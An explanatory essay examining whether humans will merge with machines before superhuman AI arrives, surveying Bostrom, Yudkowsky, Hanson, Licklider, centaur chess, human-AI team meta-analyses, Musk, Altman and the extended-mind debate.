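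A reader quotes Bostrom's reasons in the comments on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book's argument. The most practical reason is the risk of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection and bleeding, shift out of place, and impair thinking. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, color naming and verbal memory. A healthy person would want a very large benefit before taking risks that a severely disabled patient might accept.

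Bostrom doubts that the benefit would be large, because he thinks enhancement is much harder than therapy. An artificial retina or a device that bypasses a severed nerve restores a function that the rest of the brain can already use. A healthy person, he argues, could get most of what an implant might offer, including internet access, by using her eyes and hands with a computer outside her body.

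The eyes are also hard to improve on. Bostrom gives the capacity of the retina as nearly 10 million bits per second, about ten times what Vinge thought a link into the optic nerve might carry. The visual cortex is also highly adapted to extracting meaning from this signal. Extra data would do little to speed up thought unless the parts of the brain that interpret it were upgraded too, and those parts make up almost the whole brain. An enhancer would therefore need what Bostrom calls a "whole brain prosthesis", which is an artificial general intelligence and could be housed outside the body without neurosurgery.

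His remaining objection is to linking brains to each other. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so he thinks people could not "download" one another's thoughts directly.

The objection about surgery depends more than the others on the technology of the time. The evidence from Parkinson's patients concerns deep-brain stimulation electrodes. Commenters on the diagrams replied that electrodes would become smaller or could stay on the brain's surface. They also expected therapy to gradually become enhancement, as may already be happening with drugs for attention disorders. But safer surgery would not change the capacity of the retina or make the brain think faster.

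An estimate of the brain's output supports Bostrom on this point. Paradromics, a company that makes brain interfaces, reports a calculation by Zheng and Meister that all human behavior carries less than 100 bits per second. If that is right, a device with full access to a person's thoughts could transmit everything the person wanted to do through a 1959 telephone modem, and a faster connection would not give them more to communicate.

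Bostrom's step from "upgrade the brain" to "build a complete artificial one" is too quick, because many partial prostheses lie in between. One commenter argued that for some time computers would be able to reproduce some parts of the brain but not others, and that a hybrid would then do better than either alone. This is plausible, but such a hybrid needs an implant only if its parts must exchange signals faster than the senses allow. A mathematician can use a proof-checking program through a screen, but a prosthesis that enlarged her working memory would probably have to be connected to her brain, because she draws on that memory from moment to moment. The case for interfaces as a route to superintelligence therefore depends on whether engineers could build many useful prostheses that need such a connection before they could build a whole mind.

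Even if Bostrom is right on every point, he has shown only that interfaces are a poor way to make the first superintelligence. A separate computer is enough for someone who wants a superintelligent adviser, but someone who wants to become superintelligent may still want an implant after machines have surpassed her. Vinge's single threshold would then split into two events, with superhuman machines first and merger later or never.

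### Building a 747 or enlarging a bird

Bostrom's objections to interfaces do not apply to emulation, which requires no lasting link to a living brain. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AI would come before that kind of enhancement too. In a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather scan people into computers, neuron by neuron, and upgrade them until they are superintelligent.

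He thinks this could hardly happen first. A faithful simulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself. Before anyone could make a complete scan, researchers would have spent some years trying to understand very detailed pictures of neural circuits. Running the copy would only reproduce the original person. To make her smarter, engineers would have to know what the parts of her brain do and how they contribute to intelligence. By then they would have more computing power, and probably much better cognitive science, than they needed to build an AI, and somebody would presumably have built one.

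Yudkowsky's deeper reason is that the brain did not evolve to be modified. Its parts work within narrow limits, and he points out that a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. An enhanced person might become cleverer but lose her sanity, and the risk would grow the further she moved from the original design. Engineers can design an AI from the start to be modified. Yudkowsky compares the choice to aviation, where he expects it to be easier to design a 747 from scratch than to enlarge a bird or fit one with jet engines.

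He also expected regulators to block experiments on people. But he was not strongly confident in the conclusion, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found a safer and easier way to augment humans.

Part of this argument reflects the mid-2000s, when many futurists expected molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. In an early draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) thought nanotechnology was the most probable way to scan a brain in enough detail, and also a way to make a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains together. If electron microscopes could do the scanning, a possibility he mentions, it could become possible without such computing power. The rest of the argument does not need nanotechnology. AI has since advanced without the detailed knowledge of the brain that an upgrade would require, which fits the order he predicted.

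The argument from the brain's fragility is weaker against additions that leave the brain unchanged. In Vinge's example, a person with a doctorate and a workstation has not rewritten any neurons, so the fragility of her brain doesn't matter. Yudkowsky's remark about jet engines covers such additions, but his evidence is mostly about modifying the brain itself. Bostrom's bottleneck does give a reason to doubt that such additions would help.

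Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* disputes the order on biological grounds. It argues that researchers have little idea how to find the tiny fraction of possible programs that would behave intelligently, and that by 2050 human intelligence will be advancing rapidly too. At the time of writing, sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000, clinics could already select embryos, and gene editing was improving. The claim about programs has aged badly. The biological route also has an unavoidable delay, since a child born from a selected embryo in 2030 would hardly be doing research before the 2050s. If this route did come first, it would produce superhuman people who had not merged with machines.

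Yudkowsky has become more hopeful about biology without changing his mind about the order. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of its online supplement, they say that enhancement seems to them a real possibility after conversations with biotechnology researchers. They have in mind people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might notice and correct their own errors of reasoning. But in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they answer "No", even with brain-computer interfaces. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racecar is possible in principle, they say, but racecars would come first.

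### When the first machines are former people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world of brain emulations, which he calls ems, where the two forecasts could come true together. He told Klein in *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that emulation is one of the standard routes to human-level AI, and that in the book he works out what happens if it provides the first cheap human-level AI.

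According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks emulation requires fast, cheap computers and brain scanners, and good models of brain cells. In his talk *The Age of Em*, he says that if someone connected the emulation to eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it would talk and work much as the original did. It would have to be persuaded that it was the copy, because it would remember having been the human a moment earlier. He expects all this within roughly a century.

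An em running at ordinary speed would be human-level AI, about as intelligent as the person scanned. Ems would become superhuman through speed and numbers. Most ems in Hanson's world think much faster than humans, and they reproduce by copying themselves exactly. At a million times human speed, an em engineer could do a century of thinking in under an hour.

Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after living through a thousand years. A fast em would still far outdo living people at most intellectual work, so it meets the usual definition of superintelligence. Someone would have to redesign the em to produce what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a mind different in quality, and Yudkowsky's warnings about tampering with brains would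 apply again.

If a fast em counts both as superhuman and as a person who has joined a machine, its arrival fulfills both forecasts with almost no lag, but only for the people who are scanned. Those people could be few, because ems multiply by copying and a large population could come from a small number of originals. In Hanson's summary, everyone else lives comfortably "on the margins of the em society", retired because human labor no longer earns anything. For them, machines have surpassed humans, but humans have not merged with machines.

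The economist Bryan Caplan disputes even the limited claim. He argues in Econlib (2016) that ems would differ only modestly from other general AIs, since employers would choose robot-like people to copy. If he is right, the arrival of ems would look much more like the arrival of machines than a merger. In another post, Econlib (2016), he complains that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Caplan thinks the book tacitly assumes that ems are as human as anyone, and he notes that it gives only about 2 percent of its pages to biological humans. The merger half of the scenario needs that assumption, or at least the assumption that the person scanned survives as the em, but the machine half needs neither, because ems could take over the world's work even if no one survived as an em.

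Bostrom doubts that faithful ems would come first. In his article for The Conversation, he accepts that a good enough emulation might keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. He thinks the technology would first yield cruder copies with distorted, "human-ish" minds. Even earlier, the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. The two forecasts would therefore come true together only if scanners and cell models became almost perfect before anyone used the partial results, and before AI developers reached superhuman intelligence without scanning brains. Those developers have made far more progress since 2016 than anyone has made toward emulating a human brain.

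## Partnership with machines before machines that surpass us

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines to match people before people can merge with them. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) had already forecast the opposite order in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances.

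Licklider based the length of this interim on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", so he committed to the order of events but to almost nothing about when they would happen.

### What Licklider meant by symbiosis

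Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree can't reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larvae can't eat without the tree. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way, and he contrasted this with two kinds of system that already existed. In a "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the direction and the machine merely extends an arm or an eye. In a "humanly extended machine", the designers wanted full automation, and people do the jobs that the designers could not automate.

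In a symbiosis, the computer would take part while the person was still working out what the problem was. Computers in 1960 could not do this, because a programmer had to foresee every alternative. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week, when the battle is already over, he receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to simulate.

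His evidence that a partnership would help came from a study of himself alone. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then compared them in a few seconds. He concluded that machines could do most of this preparation. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses and judge the results, while computers tested the hypotheses, ran simulations and drew the graphs.

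In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned a similar idea into a research program in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person's abilities as the product of a system of language, tools, methods and training, so people would get the full benefit of a better computer only if they also changed how they worked. His laboratory developed the computer mouse, which he demonstrated in 1968 along with on-screen editing and linked documents. The program did not depend on any forecast of when machines would surpass people.

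If a partnership through screens counts, Licklider was right that partnership would come before machines that surpass us. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) judged that computers had only begun to make a dent in general thinking within about the past year. Licklider's five years of development would have ended in 1965, so by 2023 the interim had lasted almost sixty years, about four times the fifteen he had suggested. His technical forecasts were less accurate. He gave speech recognition five years, and Karpathy puts the true figure at 62.

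But the partnership that came first was very loose. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", yet Karpathy notes that the equipment Licklider had in mind was a large display on which a group of people could draw. This kind of partnership didn't require access to the brain, so its early arrival is only a weak reason to expect merger before superhuman machines.

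### Wanting integration to come first

Most people who now place integration with machines before superhuman AI are describing what they want to happen. Elon Musk co-founded the brain-interface company Neuralink partly because he fears what AI will do to people who have not joined with it. In a 2018 interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared their prospects to those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small areas of a world controlled by smarter primates, humans. He said symbiosis with AI would keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence.

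By August 2024 he had a more technical argument. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says that people put out less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day including sleep and counting each token, roughly a word, as one bit. For an AI that could communicate at terabits per second, he says, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". He thinks an AI would have trouble finding out how to make people happy, just as people do with plants. Implants might raise human output by three to six orders of magnitude, which he thinks could help align AI with what people collectively want, though he doesn't claim it would be a panacea.

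Musk acknowledges that speaking makes people compress a complicated idea into a few words, which may force them to work out what is essential. He expects them to become more verbose if the channel gets faster. In that case, a channel a thousand times faster would carry much less than a thousand times as much thought, which fits Bostrom's doubt that the channel is what holds people back.

Musk also does not forecast that the interfaces will arrive in time. In 2018 he thought they were "on the order of a decade" away. In 2024 he expected some sort of "futuristic cyborg" in ten to fifteen years, or between 2034 and 2039. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, an Economist article about a July 2026 interview, reports that he now predicts AI may surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years. By these dates, superhuman AI would arrive about three to eight years before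 the cyborgs. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of the same interview, adds that he thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten years, which may also be before the cyborgs could help.

Dean Ball, who writes on technology policy, made a fuller case in early 2024 for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he expects everyone to have an expert AI assistant, and soon afterward the equivalent of a company with ten, a hundred and then a thousand employees. He thinks augmenting human brains is probably the only way to keep up with the flood of information and invention that would follow.

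Ball mostly has wearable devices in mind, such as earphones that could pick up the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. AI could then use a person's tacit knowledge, the skills and hunches she can't put into words. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, he argued in a later essay that a merge would also tie human interests to those of AI.

He is certain that such devices will reach consumers, but he admits that nobody knows whether they would let people keep pace with AI. His view depends heavily on his belief that each AI "employee" can become only so intelligent, while the number of them is far less limited. A manager can direct a thousand employees who are about as clever as she is, and a better link to them would help. If they were all far more intelligent than she is, her judgment would be worth little to the firm even with a better link.

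Yudkowsky and Soares also want enhancement to come first, but don't believe it can outpace AI development. In their 2025 book, they call on governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and hope that people with greatly enhanced intelligence could use the time to work out how to build it safely. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen surveyed possible methods, including brain-computer interfaces, and favored genetic changes made before birth. The plan would delay superhuman AI, but it would bring merger closer only if the enhanced people went on to invent a way for humans to merge with machines.

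At the 2026 TED conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix forecast that his audience would eventually choose to have chips in their brains. A colleague would get one first, he said, and the holdouts would give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026, which carries the opening of a Politico article about the talk). The article says there is good reason to be skeptical. Phoenix's mechanism also works only while a person with a chip is worth more to an employer than an AI alone, because after that the person with the chip would lose their job too.

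### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the best-known history of people and machines competing as teams. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the computers canceled his advantage in calculating tactics, and this match ended 3–3.

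In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed people to enter with any computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes how the engines in early teams calculated and checked tactics while the people contributed strategic judgment and long-term plans. Kasparov argued in 2010 that skillful use of several engines could make up for weaker chess.

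*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 these teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. In chess, at least, machines therefore overtook the best person well before they overtook the best team, which was still ahead as much as eleven years after a machine had beaten the world champion. Licklider's interim would end only when machines no longer benefited from a human partner, which could be some time after they had surpassed any person working alone.

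The human share of the work shrank as the engines improved. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov observed that people moved from supplying strategy to "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fit their broader plans. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes a moving boundary between decisions a person can still improve and those the engine makes at least as well alone.

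Shoresh built chess teams entirely out of software to see what might still be gained from teamwork. One member was Maia, a program that imitates human players, and the other was Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Shoresh found that the two could in principle gain a lot from working together, which suggests that even a much stronger player can sometimes benefit from a weaker one. But the team has to know when to listen to the weaker player, and this was harder to work out when the two were unequal in strength.

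### Human-AI teams against AI alone

Outside chess, most of the evidence comes from short experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different scales, it expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.23.

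The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one study, the same kind of participants worked on several tasks with an AI that was equally accurate on each. The combination did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was better than the participants, but beat both at identifying birds, where the participants were better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own answer.

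Few of those experiments used generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combinations fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

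The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so it is unclear whether the shortfall has grown, but it appeared again in an almost entirely new set of studies. The agents may have made mistakes that the authors missed, since the authors checked only thirty papers at each stage. The authors also accepted only peer-reviewed work, so most of the AI systems in the sample are probably older than those people now use.

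Evidence from medicine mostly fits the same pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) examines 8,723 judgments by clinicians in six settings. In every setting, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The differences were not always large. For melanoma, clinicians using the AI fell short of the AI alone by about a quarter as much as they gained from using it, and this shortfall was only about twice its standard error. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a more striking 2024 trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses although the model did very well by itself.

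| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* |
| Coding benchmark | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* |

In the two rows where the person was better than the AI, the team did better than either alone. If this pattern held, teams would lose to a superhuman machine at almost everything.

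The pattern has exceptions. The centaurs of 2005 played better than engines that were already stronger than the humans alone. They also had several machines and practice in using them, which participants in a short experiment usually lack. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a standard algorithm and a language model. They did about 10 percent better than the model without people or people without the model, whichever did better, though both also had the algorithm's help.

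### Would closer coupling change the result?

Defenders of symbiosis can reply that hardly any of these experiments tested it. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job instead of dividing it. This arrangement is closer to Licklider's humanly extended machine than to his symbiosis, since the AI could have finished the task and the person was there to approve the answer.

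Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better by 0.22, with an uncertainty range of −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the labor. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the labor as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies that did so may also have differed in other ways.

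A better partnership might have scored much higher on the hotel reviews. The AI misjudged 27 percent of them. If people had judged 55 percent of those correctly, the same as their overall rate, a team that always knew which member to believe would have scored 73 + 0.55 × 27, or about 88 percent, instead of 69.

The possible gain shrinks as the machine improves. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, the same person could add only about half a percentage point. She would also have to find the one case in a hundred where the AI was wrong, without overruling it in many of the other ninety-nine.

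Tighter coupling would therefore need to help the team choose which member to believe. In image-classification data, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) relates the gain from teamwork to metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a member's confidence tracks whether they are right. Teams gained 5.8 percent when the two members' sensitivity differed most and 2.1 percent when it differed least. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the difference, so the difference has to roughly quadruple for the gain to double.

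Bandwidth is probably not the obstacle here. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a radiology study in which doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Sending those predictions faster would not have corrected either mistake. A device that measured a doctor's uncertainty more accurately than she could report it might have helped, but such a device is closer to Ball's hope of tapping tacit knowledge than to Musk's faster output. The experiments also don't show what would happen if an implant enlarged a person's working memory, because using the machine would then no longer mean choosing between its finished answer and her own.

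Musk also suggests a role for people that does not depend on improving the machine's answers. He says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, the part of the brain he associates with basic desires, yet devotes much of its effort to satisfying those desires. AI might serve people in the same way, with humans as a "source of will". Licklider gave people a similar role, setting the goals, though he added "at least in the early years". Such a partnership could continue long after machines had surpassed people at everything else, but it would not have to begin before then.

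## Merging as a gradual process that has already begun

Kurzweil, Musk and Phoenix all expect people to merge with machines in the future. Altman thinks the merge is already under way and will have no particular date. In 2017 he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075, but he did not pick a year himself. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier and seemed gradual, and he said that "gradual processes are hard to notice". He suggested that people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment.

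### What Altman thinks has begun

His evidence was the influence of phones, social media feeds and search engines. He claimed that phones "control us" and that no single person still understands the algorithms behind them. He had been badly addicted to the internet himself until he made a real effort to resist. He called the present phase "co-evolution", in which AI changes people and people then improve the AI.

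Altman also wanted the merge to happen. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one, so humans and AI should form "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman extended the idea to superintelligence. He wrote that the takeoff had started, but that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He said people quickly get used to each advance, going from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". He did allow for some abrupt steps, such as a breakthrough in materials science that might lead to high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces a year later. Some people would then probably "plug in", he wrote.

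Altman's statements in 2026 are harder to reconcile. In May he posted that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, by the writer Émile Torres (2026), contrasts this with Altman's earlier talk of merging. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him telling The New Yorker that winning would mean that "people crazy uplevel". In July he said that we are now in the singularity and added, "This is the moment", which is odd because he had objected to the word "singularity" for implying a single moment.

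He has also started Merge Labs, which aims to connect brains to AI without implants. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, he has said he would not put anything in his own head but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can take every new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived. This is a weakness in the gradual view because it is hard to say what would count as evidence that the transformation had not arrived. To test Altman's claim, we need an account of when a machine stops being something a person uses and becomes part of their mind.

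### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) offered such an account in *The Extended Mind*. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in her head, but only about 300 to rotate it with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so the button helps them decide on a move as well as make it.

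Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would say the implant's work is part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and the main difference is that the button is outside her skull. They conclude that when something in the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

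Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends the principle from thinking to belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

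An obvious objection is that Inga's brain has a much faster link to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer with a third person, Lucy, whose biological memory has only a slow link to the rest of her mind. Lucy is less efficient, but she still has beliefs. If they are right, a machine could become part of someone's mind without a brain-computer interface, so merger would not require Kurzweil's link to the neocortex. They allow, however, that conscious experience may depend only on what happens inside the head.

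Clark later called people "natural-born cyborgs" in the title of a 2003 book. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes his claim that humans, "more than any other creature on the planet", use instruments, media and notations to complement their basic biological abilities.

This supports Altman's claim that merging has begun, but not his claim that it began recently. Clark and Chalmers also discuss slide rules, pen and paper, and language. If those extend the mind, people have been merging with their tools for thousands of years.

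Altman's examples also fit the theory poorly. The Tetris player uses the button to solve a problem of her own, whereas a social media feed that determines how a user feels is acting on the user's mind to serve whatever goal its creators gave it. An advertisement may do that too, but nobody thinks it becomes part of the viewer's mind. The search engine is a better example, because people use it to find things out.

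### Does an AI assistant meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers say that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it is a constant in his life, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. An AI assistant meets these conditions for some people and some tasks.

**Constant availability.** An assistant on a phone is nearly always within reach, and Clark and Chalmers allow occasional interruptions, since Inga loses access to her memory when she sleeps. In an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman answered a question about the early internet by recalling a day when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped working. The interviewer joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman said, but the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't.

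Those engineers seem to rely on Codex at work much as Otto relies on his notebook. But this condition requires regular use as well as availability, since Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting his notebook. Someone who answers most questions from memory and only occasionally asks an assistant does not depend on it in this way. In 2025 Altman wrote that most people were not yet "talking to AI all day".

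**Ready access.** An assistant is easy enough to consult for a simple question, and Lucy's case suggests that a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. Clark and Chalmers become more doubtful when someone struggles to retrieve information and gets mixed results. A user who has to rewrite her request five times is in that position.

Otto's notebook also differs from an AI assistant in that it already contained the museum's address when he looked. If a woman asks an assistant to draft an argument, the draft does not exist until she asks, and a second request might produce a different one, so she can't have believed it all along. The assistant's work here is more like rotating a Tetris shape than like storing a belief. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) call such cases "midtended" and place them between creation that a person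 directs from within and processes that extend beyond her body.

**Automatic endorsement.** Otto doesn't check his notebook against another source. Some people treat AI the same way. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that users may accept AI's answers without enough scrutiny because the answers are fluent and sound plausible. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a randomized study in which students wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The essays were of similar quality, but the students with ChatGPT did much less to monitor and regulate their own work. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness".

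Other users compare several options or go back and forth with the assistant. The same article cites studies in which this kind of use modestly improved higher-order thinking. The radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight showed even less of Otto's automatic trust.

If merging with a machine requires automatically endorsing its output, a careless user counts as more merged than a careful one, which seems strange. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* gives a reason to doubt this requirement. It describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though the names are always right. He doesn't automatically endorse his memory for names, yet it is surely part of his mind. So perhaps a person can merge with a machine that she continues to question, as long as she relies on it in most of what she does.

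Clark and Chalmers also note that Otto wrote the address in his notebook because he had accepted it as true. They were unsure whether belief requires such past acceptance. If it doesn't, a user who trusts and depends on her AI assistant enough already believes every fact it could give her, including the populations of towns she has never heard of. If it does, only information she has already accepted, such as her appointments and notes, can count as her beliefs. According to UNIAN, Altman wants AI to remember "our whole life", which would make it much more like Otto's notebook.

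In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. The same seems largely true of AI assistants today. A programmer who works through one all day may have extended part of her thinking into it, while someone who uses one to plan a holiday probably hasn't. Clark and Chalmers accept that the cases in between may have no definite answer, but they do not think this makes the clear cases less clear.

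### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole approach rests on a mistake. They begin with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" Clark, they say, would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. A nerve cell is coupled to the muscle it controls but is not part of the muscle, and a notebook can likewise be closely coupled to Otto without being part of his mind. They call it the "coupling-constitution fallacy" to infer that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to it.

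The argument about Otto does not have to take that step. It relies on how the notebook guides what he does, and the close coupling matters because it lets the notebook do so. Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, Aizawa's co-author) and Maher also deny, in *Cognitive Spread*, that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication".

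Adams and Aizawa have a better objection, which is that what happens inside the tool matters. They think cognitive processes must involve meaning that does not come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would. A brain state can't get its meaning that way, because nobody can pick out a particular pattern of firing neurons and agree on what it means. The ink in Otto's notebook has only conventional meaning, so on their view the notebook takes no part in his thinking.

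An AI assistant is a harder case than a notebook. The words it produces have conventional meanings, but its internal states formed during training, without its developers deciding what each one would stand for. So Adams and Aizawa's reason for thinking that neurons don't get their meaning by convention seems to apply to the assistant's states too, though it doesn't show that those states mean anything in their own right.

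Some of their other evidence is out of date. They argued that brains process information differently from phones, personal computers and DVD players, and pointed out that only brains could handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions or enable someone to drive. Machines can now do all three, though they may still do so very differently from brains. Some defenders of the extended mind would not object to that difference. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of the theory, in which tools extend the mind because they complement the brain, and need not resemble it.

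None of this establishes the merger Altman describes. If the assistant does some thinking of its own, the user and the assistant may be two thinkers working together. Adams and Maher suggest that cognition spreads across a coupled system only when the whole system takes responsibility for what it says and means. If a lawyer files a brief that cites a case her AI assistant invented, she alone has to answer for it, so by this standard she and the assistant are not yet a single thinker.

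*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind from "distributed cognition", an approach that studies how people and tools share cognitive work without treating the individual as the only unit. The way an office divides cognitive work between staff and tools could change completely without any of the staff having merged with a machine.

Adams and Aizawa accept extended cognition as a logical possibility and deny only that it actually occurs, according to Piredda's (2017) *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. They would therefore dispute Altman's claim that merging has begun, but could accept a forecast that it will begin.

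### What would count as a sign?

Hudson objected that tools alone do not make a merger, and also doubted that Altman's examples showed anything new. Social media may polarize people, but Hudson noted that television had drawn similar complaints and that many of these problems had developed over a long time. Many adults trust calculators to do sums they could not do by hand.

He proposed other signs, chiefly technical progress "with humans out of the loop". He saw a small example in the new plays that AI programs had discovered in Go and chess. Later signs might include AI that discovered new materials or chemicals, software that optimized itself to get much more performance out of existing hardware, and machines that printed and assembled their own parts and so developed new manufacturing methods faster than people could.

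Although Hudson began by distinguishing the singularity from Altman's merge, his tests mostly track the singularity. They are good signs that machines are becoming more capable and independent, but poor signs of merger. If an AI discovered new alloys while all the scientists were asleep, that would be evidence for the forecast of superhuman machine intelligence. It would also suggest less need for a merger, since the machine could make progress without people.

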